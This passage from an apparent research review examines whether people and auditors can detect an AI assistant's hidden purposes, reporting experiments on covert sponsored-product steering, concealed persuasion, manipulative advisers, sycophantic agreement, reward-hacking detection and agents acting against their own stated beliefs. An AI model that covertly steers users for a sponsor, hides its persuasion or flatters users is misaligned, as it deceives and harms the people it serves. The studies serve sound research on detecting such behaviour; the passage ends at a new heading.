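| Less toxicity | 8 billion | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 72.9% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50% in both columns of results. Some of the shortfall in the first column is probably unavoidable, because even on high-risk prompts the original models wrote toxic text only about 12 to 26% of the time, so in many pairs neither text was toxic. The second column shows a clearer difference between the objectives. Toxicity is often visible in the wording, whereas helpfulness depends on what the person needed, and a larger model hardly improved the result.

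These results are encouraging, but the conditions were rather favourable. The models were small, the reward was a simple weighted sum, and the auditor could compare each model with a copy from before the training under investigation, which a developer usually has but the traveller does not. The retraining check also leaves some ambiguity, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour on similar prompts.

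In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) similarly compare models before and after training. When they tested their method on five known reward models, the reconstructed reward agreed with the true one on 83.8 to 87.8% of pairs. This is not directly comparable with the figures above, which count how often the inferred reward favoured the trained model's text. The researchers then break the reconstructed reward into recognisable features to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through shortcuts such as padding its answers. They need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of a shortcut to tell it from legitimate features. An auditor would therefore have to suspect that an assistant favours sponsors, and collect examples of it, before using this method to trace the preference to particular features.

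### What internal evidence adds

In their maze experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues first looked at behaviour alone. The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was trying to reach the target and had more trouble in harder mazes.

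The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from the model's internal activity explained some of the errors more specifically. In mazes with few walls, 88.4% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. In the mazes with the most walls, only 37.4% would have been, so most errors there need another explanation. Some wrong moves will also fit an inaccurate map by chance. When a move contradicted the decoded map, it was usually right in the real maze, which suggests that some of the mistakes in the maps came from the decoding and not from the model's own representation of the maze.

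Arghal and colleagues could also partly predict the model's moves from its internal activity. They decoded the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activity afterward. They decoded the next five moves exactly in up to 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence that the model had a plan, though a coarse one.

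Attempts to change the model's move by altering a single layer failed in all 456 cases. Replacing the activity at every layer with activity from a different maze always changed the move, but that is nearly the same as showing the model the other maze.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, further investigated whether the model acts on the information inside it. The team placed the same model in a single maze with a key and a locked door. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to its moves to estimate how much it valued each position, then used those values to predict held-out moves. The predictions were right 45.2% of the time for moves made after reasoning and 29.2% for moves made without it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The method did substantially better on moves from a perfect planner.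 The model's instructions stated its goal plainly, so even a simple, known aim can be hard to reconstruct from imperfect behaviour.

Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved in that direction anyway. Adding a single sentence in favour of the second-choice move to the model's written reasoning usually switched it to that move. This worked 62.5% of the time even when the model had been almost certain of another move. Edits to its internal activity that aimed at a particular move succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits, though Okcu and colleagues caution that other kinds of edit might work better. An investigator who found that a travel assistant internally represents which airlines pay commission would still have to show that this information affects the ranking.

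### How the experiments compare with the proofs

Ng and Russell's result implies that behaviour will leave some aims ambiguous, and Starace and Soule's experiment suggests which ones. Characters who want wealth act differently throughout a game from characters who want speed, so their behaviour reveals these simple drives. Different value systems lead to many of the same actions and differ mainly in how they settle conflicts, and most of that difference stayed hidden in the experiment. If the same holds for travel assistants, an observer could learn fairly easily that one mainly pursues low prices or completed bookings, but not what it will do when the traveller's interests conflict with a sponsor's.

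The experimental limits are less firm than the mathematical ones. A better network might recover more than 34.0% of the value systems, since changing the type of network had raised the figure from 24%. But the proofs hold whatever method the observer uses. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that inferring goals and beliefs together requires further assumptions. The successful experiments supplied such assumptions, as a list of four motivations or an earlier copy of the model.

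Starace and Soule's results also suggest that behaviour can expose bad values more easily than it can confirm good ones. But their evil characters had no reason to hide their values. An agent that behaved moderately to avoid notice would look much like a neutral one. Starace and Soule expect accuracy to fall further against agents that try to mislead the observer.

Cao and colleagues proved that watching an agent in suitably different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. In practice, someone has to choose those environments well. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests whether AI coding agents can reconstruct a hidden program's strategy from its behaviour. The agents recovered a substantial part of the strategy just by watching, and even imperfect reconstructions helped them devise counter-strategies. The option to run their own experiments helped only agents that could identify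 what they were unsure of and design a test to settle it.

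## Experiments on whether users notice a conflicting purpose

Starace and Soule's networks learned from thousands of games before they had to name a character's motives, whereas a traveller has only one conversation with an assistant to go on, and usually no reason to treat it as evidence of the assistant's motives. To study what people notice in that position, researchers have had ordinary users talk to an assistant whose purpose competes with theirs, then asked them what they saw.

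### One book in five

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers ran two experiments and registered their predictions before each.

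One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results without labelling them as sponsored. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched its query, one of them sponsored.

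- With *placement*, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- With *persuasion*, its instructions also told it to talk the user into choosing the sponsored book.
- With *labelled persuasion*, users also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each of them.
- With *concealed persuasion*, the instructions told the model to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so.

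| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Accuracy of those who reported it | Detection score for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

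Swapping the search page for a chatbot made no reliable difference to what people chose. Telling the chatbot to persuade them raised the share who chose a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points compared with placement alone, yet only 22% reported any steering. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

The last column combines two questions that participants answered after choosing. The first was whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. The 17.9% for persuasion is the average score, and it is low mainly because more than three-quarters of the group reported no bias. Those who did report bias could usually identify the book the chatbot had been promoting.

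Some reports of steering probably reflected general suspicion. About one in nine people who used the search page reported steering, but the books they named were sponsored hardly more often than chance would predict. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the share who reported steering was not reliably higher, but those who did named sponsored books much more often. A few people had evidently noticed the chatbot steering them, but most had not, and twice as many people as chance would predict still chose a sponsored book.

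### Why the steering was hard to see

Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored books and other books within the same conversation. Under open persuasion, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book and were much more likely to connect it with the user's tastes. They also attached warnings to the other books, or described them in a flat sentence that gave no reason to read them. This treatment of the other books was a better predictor than any praise of whether a participant would choose a sponsored book. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so they cannot be sure that this treatment caused the choices.

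If the assistant steered shoppers by describing unsponsored books dully, the low detection scores make sense. A shopper can recognise a hard sell, but a dull sentence about a book she has never heard of looks like a fair description of a dull book. An honest assistant would also be more enthusiastic about some books than others, so one warm recommendation is weak evidence of a hidden sponsor. Similarly, the traveller could not learn whom her assistant served from fifty bookings in which no conflict arose. The researchers could see the pattern because they had more than a thousand conversations and a list of the sponsored books.

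When the instructions required concealment, the models toned all this down. The extra length fell to 29 words, and the gap in personal appeals between sponsored and other books halved. The chatbot became less influential, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book. An operator could reasonably accept less influence in exchange for giving fewer customers a reason to complain.

### What the label did

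Salvi and colleagues predicted that the warning and labels would reduce the chatbot's influence. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so they can rule out that the labels cancelled the chatbot's influence, but not that they reduced it a little. They collected data from the labelled and concealed groups about two weeks after the other three groups, which makes comparisons across the two experiments slightly less reliable than comparisons within each.

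Sixty percent of people who had received a warning and seen the labels still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants took the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly declared promotion does not count as bias, in which case the detection score understates what they knew. In either case, the label did not lead most people to discount the advice. The models occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

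### What people did once they knew

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the five conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again.

The share of people keeping the book fell by only 1.2 percentage points in the search group, compared with 3.2 points after chat placement and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels. In the unlabelled persuasion group, about a sixth of those who had previously kept their books (26 people) gave them up, and five people switched the other way.

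Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction, because people who are merely talked into something should drop it when offered cash. Another, less worrying explanation is that people had little reason to give the book back, even after learning that they had been steered towards it. The software picked the sponsored book at random from five that suited the request, so on average the steering did not leave them with a worse one. People might react differently if the steering had harmed them, for example if they learned that they had paid twice the going fare for a trip.

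The labelled group's reaction is harder to explain, because they knew about the promotion from the start. Perhaps they learned only from the explanation afterwards that the chatbot had been arguing for the sponsored books and not just listing them.

### Advertisements that look like suggestions

People can notice a product in a chatbot's reply without noticing that anyone paid to have it mentioned, as Tang, Sun and colleagues found in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. They told 179 participants that the study assessed a chatbot's personality, then had them spend about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One version of the chatbot carried no advertising. A second worked products into its replies, matched to the topic and to what it had inferred about the user. A third did the same but added a small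 blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

In the groups that saw advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. This may be why people rated GPT-4o's replies as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none.

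About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link said they never noticed it, and only a few clicked on it. More people, roughly 18, asked the chatbot about the advertising, and others told it to leave the products out. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Participants mostly began to view the products negatively only late in the session, when the questionnaire turned to advertising. Many then called the practice manipulative or intrusive. The brand names had been on the screen throughout, but people had found innocent explanations for them.

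The six groups had only about thirty people each, so small differences between them mean little. The advertising was also unusually heavy. The chatbot put a product into every reply where one was remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. A company that did so less often would be harder to catch.

Companies may end up hiding advertisements without meaning to deceive anyone. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 human judgements about where in a chatbot's answer an advertisement should go. People tended to like an answer less when its advertisement was easier to see. Adding a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference towards placing the advertisement at the end of the answer. A company that chose the layout its users liked best would probably make its advertising less conspicuous. Ai and colleagues did not test whether people would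 notice an unlabelled advertisement.

### An experiment in which most people noticed

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found a much higher detection rate, despite its title. In the experiment, 528 people in Britain spent ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant secretly favoured *Norwegian Wood* for half of them and *Kafka on the Shore* for the other half. Its instructions were to emphasise the favoured book's strengths and downplay its weaknesses, but not to lie.

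About 61% of participants said afterwards that the assistant had been trying to influence them, and 96.3% of those named the right book. A few must have been guessing, and if their guesses split evenly between the two novels, about 57% of all participants had worked out what the assistant was doing.

Several features of the experiment made the steering easier to notice. Participants read in the instructions that the assistant acted for a seller who would rather sell some books than others, and they could win a £2 bonus for answering the questions about steering correctly. Favouritism was also easier to see with only two books. The assistant named the favoured novel about fifteen times per conversation and the other about nine. The advance notice cannot fully explain the result, since Salvi and colleagues also warned their labelled group and only 40% of that group reported steering. Having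 only one alternative to compare probably helped a good deal.

Noticing the steering did not protect participants much. Reversing its direction would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants, and the effect remained significant among those who had identified the favoured book. The effect was somewhat larger among those who noticed nothing, but that difference was not statistically reliable. One possible reason is that the researchers asked about steering only after the choice, so some participants may not have thought about it until then. Another is that knowing a book is being promoted does not make its description less appealing. Participants may also have seen no harm in going along with the steering, since the two novels were similar in price and reputation.

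### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) covers emotional problems as well as shopping. People may be less wary when discussing emotional problems, since shoppers know that somebody wants to sell them something. The study compares a neutral assistant with two manipulative ones, one with only a hidden aim and one that also had a set of psychological strategies. Some participants brought up hidden motives without being asked about them.

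| Assistant | Mentioned a hidden motive, financial decisions | Mentioned a hidden motive, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Counting unprompted remarks probably underestimates suspicion, because people can have doubts without writing them down. The suspicions about money clearly varied with what the assistants were doing, while the differences in the emotional conversations could be due to chance. At least three-quarters of participants in every group described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

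Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked about intentions directly in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used a plain chat window, and this group rated their trust that the agent had good intentions at an average of 5.02 out of 7, above the midpoint.

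The other half used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM warned them that the agent could be manipulative. It then tagged each manipulative reply, and users could click on a tagged reply to see which phrase was manipulative and what hidden aim it might serve. These participants rated the agent's intentions at 3.51. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's aim, compared with 15.3 points in the plain window. They also lowered their ratings of the agent's ethics more than their ratings of its capability, so they seem to have distinguished a bad purpose from a lack of skill.

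This effect is much stronger than the one Salvi and colleagues got from a label, though one experiment measured opinions and the other a choice of book. The interface also gave people much more information than "Sponsored" does, identifying both the agent's goal and the words it was using to achieve it. Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of the interface together, so their results don't show which parts mattered. Because every participant interacted with a manipulative agent, the experiment also cannot show whether people used the explanations to judge the agent or simply believed the interface. A false accusation against an honest assistant might have lowered its ratings just as much.

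The interface also drew on a plan that users would not normally see, in which the agent wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply. Smith and colleagues tried to do without the plan by having two of their team independently label 100 replies, but the two agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model given the same job hardly agreed with them (0.11 at best). The two researchers could study each reply for as long as they liked and knew that the agent was manipulative, so it is not surprising that ordinary users, without these advantages, miss things.

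Automated tools that flag manipulative-sounding language could also miss the conversations that influence people most. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from agents with harmful, benign or no hidden aims, and measured how far their beliefs moved. The researchers then scored the conversations with existing methods for detecting manipulation. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people changed their minds, and the strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14.

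Even people who know about a hidden aim seldom confront it. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the participants who had the DISARM interface. Users simply continued the conversation in 40.5% of the messages, disputed what the agent had said in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Disputing an agent's claims is a reasonable way to deal with a bad argument, and participants who did it more tended to change their minds less, although they may have been harder to persuade in the first place. Disputing claims works less well against an assistant that leaves things out, because the user has no statement to dispute.

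### Stakes, time and comparison

The participants had little to lose. The books cost at most ten dollars, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics where bad advice could do serious harm. People choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment might be much more careful. But they might also depend more on the adviser, and a sponsor would have more to gain from steering them. Salvi and colleagues tested only e-books, which are a matter of taste, so a reader has no objective way to tell that she chose wrongly, unlike a traveller, who can at least compare fares.

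Each of these experiments also lasted a single session. Real users return to the same assistant for months, and Salvi and colleagues point out that this could make them more trusting or more sceptical. People learn about an assistant's purpose from experience only if they find out what it did, for example when a traveller later sees a cheaper fare for her flight. Salvi and colleagues expect detection to rise as people get used to the idea that shopping assistants have sponsors.

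Participants also had nothing to compare the assistant with. Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to look the books up online, which was necessary for a clean experiment but removed the first check a wary shopper would try. Participants also couldn't make the same request to a second assistant. Comparison might help. Nearly all of Tang and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT before, and one found the advertising obvious because most language models did not advertise. Users would lose that clue if every assistant carried advertisements.

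In all these experiments, researchers wrote the instructions that gave the assistant its conflicting purpose. The experiments did not test whether people would notice an aim that arose in training, which might be less consistent and have no sponsor behind it. They also did not measure how often assistants on the market steer people, although *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that many released models favour a sponsor when an operator nudges them to, and that a short request from the user can largely prevent this. All the participants were users, so the results do not cover people such as loan applicants, who have no conversation with the system in which they could notice its purpose.

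## Studies of what makes people believe a system means well

Most people in the sponsored-book experiments did not notice the sponsor, but people who miss a sponsor still judge whether the assistant is acting in their interest. Researchers usually measure that judgment with a questionnaire.

### What the questionnaires record

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, then rate how far they agreed that the system "was developed to act in my (or the users') best interest" and that its makers had good intentions. The instructions described the system as designed to help people check facts, and participants could learn nothing else about who had made it or why. Their ratings may have been right, but they were based on impressions. The researchers had in fact prepared the system's answers in advance with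 a general-purpose language model.

Other questionnaires use "benevolence" to mean something else. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asks whether AI will have "a positive effect on most people", which is about society rather than the person answering. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) measures benevolence partly on a scale from "Apathetic" to "Empathetic". Its researchers also considered a scale from "Harmful" to "Well-intentioned", although a well-intentioned system can do harm. The travel assistant that favours airlines that pay could score well on all of these measures.

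| Source | What people rate | Why the travel assistant might score well |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Whether its makers developed it in the user's best interest | The traveller does not know about the payments |
| *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* | Whether it "has my best interests in mind" | It remembers that she likes window seats |
| *From tools to thieves* | Whether AI will be good for most people | She thinks AI helps doctors |
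| *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* | How empathetic it is | It sympathises when her flight is late |

It is also unclear how well people separate good intent from other virtues. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with 14 statements in five groups, one of them about helpful intent and attention to users' interests. In a pilot with 127 usable responses, the answers formed only three clusters. Choung and colleagues started with three groups of statements, and their American respondents' answers about benevolence and integrity merged into one.

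*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2024) tested the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most, with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy systems at work. The questionnaire's designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the answers fitted two separate scales better. Someone can therefore score low on trust without suspecting a system's makers of anything, perhaps because she has never thought about them.

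### Seeing an assistant as a person

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* distinguishes belief in an assistant's good intent from admiration for its skill. In July 2026, the researchers had 270 American Reddit users install a browser extension that showed an AI panel beside a discussion of Covid vaccines. Some participants saw only a summary of the discussion, while others also saw topic tags and a fact-check. Half of each group also saw a short rationale for the output. The researchers had prepared all the text beforehand, so participants couldn't ask the assistant questions.

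Participants rated the assistant on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. It averaged 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. The comparison is rough because the three scales use different statements, but people seem to have been more willing to credit the assistant with skill than with care for their interests.

People who saw the assistant as more like a person tended to rate its benevolence higher. Among people who judged it equally intelligent, a difference of one standard deviation in how personlike it seemed went with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in benevolence (0.335). The links between how personlike it seemed and its rated integrity (0.071) and ability (0.015) were too weak to distinguish from zero.

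Everyone assigned to the same version saw the same panel, and it served the same purpose for all of them. A participant's sense that the panel was personlike therefore could not have indicated whose interests it served.

The correlation does not establish a cause. Seeing an assistant as a person may lead people to think it cares about them, or feeling cared for may lead them to see it as a person. Some people may also give high ratings on every social measure because they like AI or tend to agree with survey statements. The researchers measured all these perceptions in one survey, immediately after the panel appeared. They randomly assigned only the number of functions and the rationale, and neither reliably changed ratings of benevolence.

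People who agreed more strongly with the four statements about the assistant being personlike usually thought better of its motives, even though one of the statements was that it "has its own intentions". Taken literally, that statement should worry a user at least as much as it reassures her, because an assistant with its own intentions may not share hers. Perhaps people imagined a helpful person because the assistant was doing something helpful. The average score for being personlike was only 2.61 out of 7, however, so most participants were not treating the assistant as a companion.

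Language probably encourages such impressions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare them to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, fluent, relevant conversation almost always came from a person, so people read it as a sign of beliefs, feelings and intentions. A language model may produce such conversation by other means. Freire and colleagues conclude that fluent text is too little evidence for these impressions, but not that every such impression is wrong.

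### Telling people that a model is a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* that a five-minute video can change how much of a mind people see in a language model. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools and described suitable tasks, and the third as possible social companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

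Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 2.76 for people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 for everyone else. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not of bodily ones. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, and it reappeared nine months later in a follow-up with 604 people.

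The language models were the same whichever video people watched, so the difference in belief came from the presentation. A travel firm could make its assistant seem to have more of a mind by advertising it as a travelling companion, without changing how it ranks options.

But seeing more of a mind in a model did not mean trusting it more. People who had watched the companion video trusted the models' outputs less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77), and the other two groups fell in between. This does not contradict the Reddit result, because trust in outputs depends largely on accuracy, and someone may think of a companion as kind but unreliable. Chen and colleagues did not ask whether the models' intentions were good.

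### Jokes and mistakes

People are more reluctant to see an intention behind a particular remark if they think an AI system made it. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 native Mandarin speakers read short written dialogues. In one, somebody reports eating fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Thirty participants believed another person had made the replies, and 29 believed an AI companion had. The researchers had scripted all the replies, which were identical for both groups.

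Participants later classified the replies that did not fit what came before.

| How participants read the reply | Attributed to a person | Attributed to an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 times | 634 times |
| Misunderstanding | 177 times | 455 times |
| Politeness | 102 times | 40 times |

Participants still most often read the AI's replies as ironic. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance because participants often treated the AI as meaning something by its words, but were quicker to assume that it had made a mistake.

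Electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded a matching difference. Ironic remarks usually produce a larger electrical response than literal ones, starting about half a second after the key word. Researchers associate this response with working out a nonliteral meaning. The gap between ironic and literal remarks was 0.62 microvolts when participants thought a person had replied and 0.35 when they thought an AI had.

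The brain recordings are hard to interpret on their own. Rao and colleagues take the smaller response to the AI as a sign that people attributed less intention to it. But within the AI group, people who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy also had smaller responses, which the researchers take to mean that these people understood the irony with less effort. If both interpretations are correct, a small response can occur either when people attribute little intention or when they attribute it easily. The participants' own classifications are clearer evidence, although the study was small and the researchers had not preregistered their predictions.

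The classifications concern what a speaker means by a remark, not whose interests the speaker serves. People may also have chosen "misunderstanding" because they thought an AI was likely to miss the point of a sentence, which is a judgement of its ability. The same tendency could still affect how the traveller reacts to an odd ranking, though these experiments don't show that it does. If she assumes the assistant has misunderstood her request, she may rephrase it and not wonder who is paying.

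### Trust that rises with agreement

People also take agreement as a sign of good character, and an assistant can easily agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The researchers collected these answers in 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

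They then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In one, 804 people imagined having written such a post and read an AI's reply. Half read a reply that approved of what the writer had done, and half read one that agreed with the forum.

In another study, reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The model was GPT-4o in two versions, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

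Participants rated two kinds of trust. Performance trust covered whether the model was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust covered whether it was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and had integrity and goodwill. Moral trust is therefore fairly close to a belief that the model means well.

| Effect of an approving model, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
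|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In the live conversations, the instructions set each model's verdict in advance. Neither model judged the quarrel on its merits, so neither deserved more credit for truthfulness, but participants gave more to the one that took their side. Many described the approving model as objective, fair or honest. According to the preprint, people who talked to the disapproving model used such words about as often, so an impression of objectivity did not help participants recognise either kind of bias.

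A system's agreement is poor evidence that it means well, because several different purposes can produce it. A company may want customers to come back, or may have trained its model on customers' ratings without meaning to flatter anyone. A system that served people's interests would sometimes tell them they were wrong. Someone who has behaved badly and gets immediate approval should therefore be slightly less confident that the adviser is looking after her interests. Approval also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Only 50% of those who had received approval did so, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

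The experiments had no neutral adviser for comparison, so some of the difference in trust may come from people marking down a model that condemned them rather than rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues say they considered neutral replies but found that people often read these as approval. The effects on trust were also modest. In the live conversations, the 9% increase in moral trust was about 0.45 points, which implies that even the disapproving model averaged roughly 5 out of 7. Participants also only predicted that they would return, and they did so after a single conversation.

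The experiment with imagined conflicts also bears on the Reddit study. Cheng and colleagues randomly varied whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The warm style had no reliable overall effect on moral trust, although the advantage of agreement was smaller in warm replies, a difference that was only just significant. The link between seeming personlike and seeming benevolent may therefore depend more on the people judging than on an assistant's tone. This comparison is loose, since a friendly tone is only one way to seem like a person and moral trust includes more than benevolence.

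Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them. An applicant who gets a loan may therefore think well of a credit model that a rejected applicant considers unfair, even though the model has no conversation with either of them in which it could flatter them. A lender that surveyed its borrowers about the model's fairness would hear only from people it had approved.

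### When people are suspicious

People trust an adviser somewhat less when they believe it is an AI. In their remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the same AI-written replies to imagined conflicts but told half of them that a person had written the replies. That group's moral trust was about 1.09 points higher, and its performance trust was about 0.56 points higher.

Yet the replies influenced both groups equally. Approval made people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. Being wary of the adviser did not make participants more cautious about the advice. Similarly, shoppers who noticed which novel a chatbot favoured were still more likely to choose it.

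Lower trust can lead people to check more, at least when checking is easy. Warren and colleagues put the evidence behind each AI verdict one click away, and participants who trusted the system less reported using that evidence more often (a correlation of −0.29). One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". It is uncertain which caused which, because people who looked at the evidence may have lost trust after finding mistakes. Only two of the ten statements in the trust score concerned the makers' intentions, so doubts about accuracy could explain most of the relationship.

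To direct their suspicion at the systems that deserve it, people need some information about who is behind each one. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) reports interviews with users of an app that identifies birds. They believed the app meant well because its developers belonged to the birdwatching community, where, one user said, "everybody is trying to be accurate". One user contrasted the app with advertisements, and another with voice assistants, which seemed "creepy" because they might be monitoring people. Two users wanted the developers to use their data, for conservation or to improve the app.

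These users were judging the makers' reputation and what the makers stood to gain, which is better evidence of purpose than a friendly manner or a flattering answer, but still indirect. Like a voice assistant, the app may collect data about its users' locations, and users cannot infer from a good reputation among birdwatchers what will happen to those data if the developers sell the app.

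## Tests and incident investigations of released models

The birdwatchers judged their app partly by what its makers stood to gain. The makers of general assistants now stand to gain from advertising. Google put advertisements in its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* cites reports that OpenAI's pilot was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks.

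*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles what the companies had said about their advertising as of May 2026. OpenAI showed advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to some users of its Free and Go plans. It said that it labelled them clearly, kept them visually separate from the answers and did not let them influence the answers' content. Microsoft also put advertisements below Copilot's answers, while Google allowed them above, below and, in some markets, inside its summaries. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

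ChatGPT seems to have kept advertisements separate from its answers. In *Ads for Agents*, a study with data from November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) mention the only audit they know of that examined advertisements in a released chatbot. The audit found that ChatGPT still showed them below its answers and apart from the text.

That audit supports only part of OpenAI's statement. Anyone can see where an advertisement sits on the screen, but nobody can tell from one answer whether it would have been different without the advertiser. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as exactly that difference:

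P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Here *x* is a product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation and π the commercial arrangement, and ∅ means no such arrangement. "Do" means that somebody sets the condition deliberately rather than just observing it. To take invented figures, if a chatbot recommended a hotel chain in 12% of conversations when the chain was a sponsor and in 9% of the same conversations when it was not, the influence would be three percentage points. OpenAI could run both versions, but a ChatGPT user sees only one. Outside researchers can get closer to this comparison by writing the operator's instructions themselves.

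### A flight at twice the price

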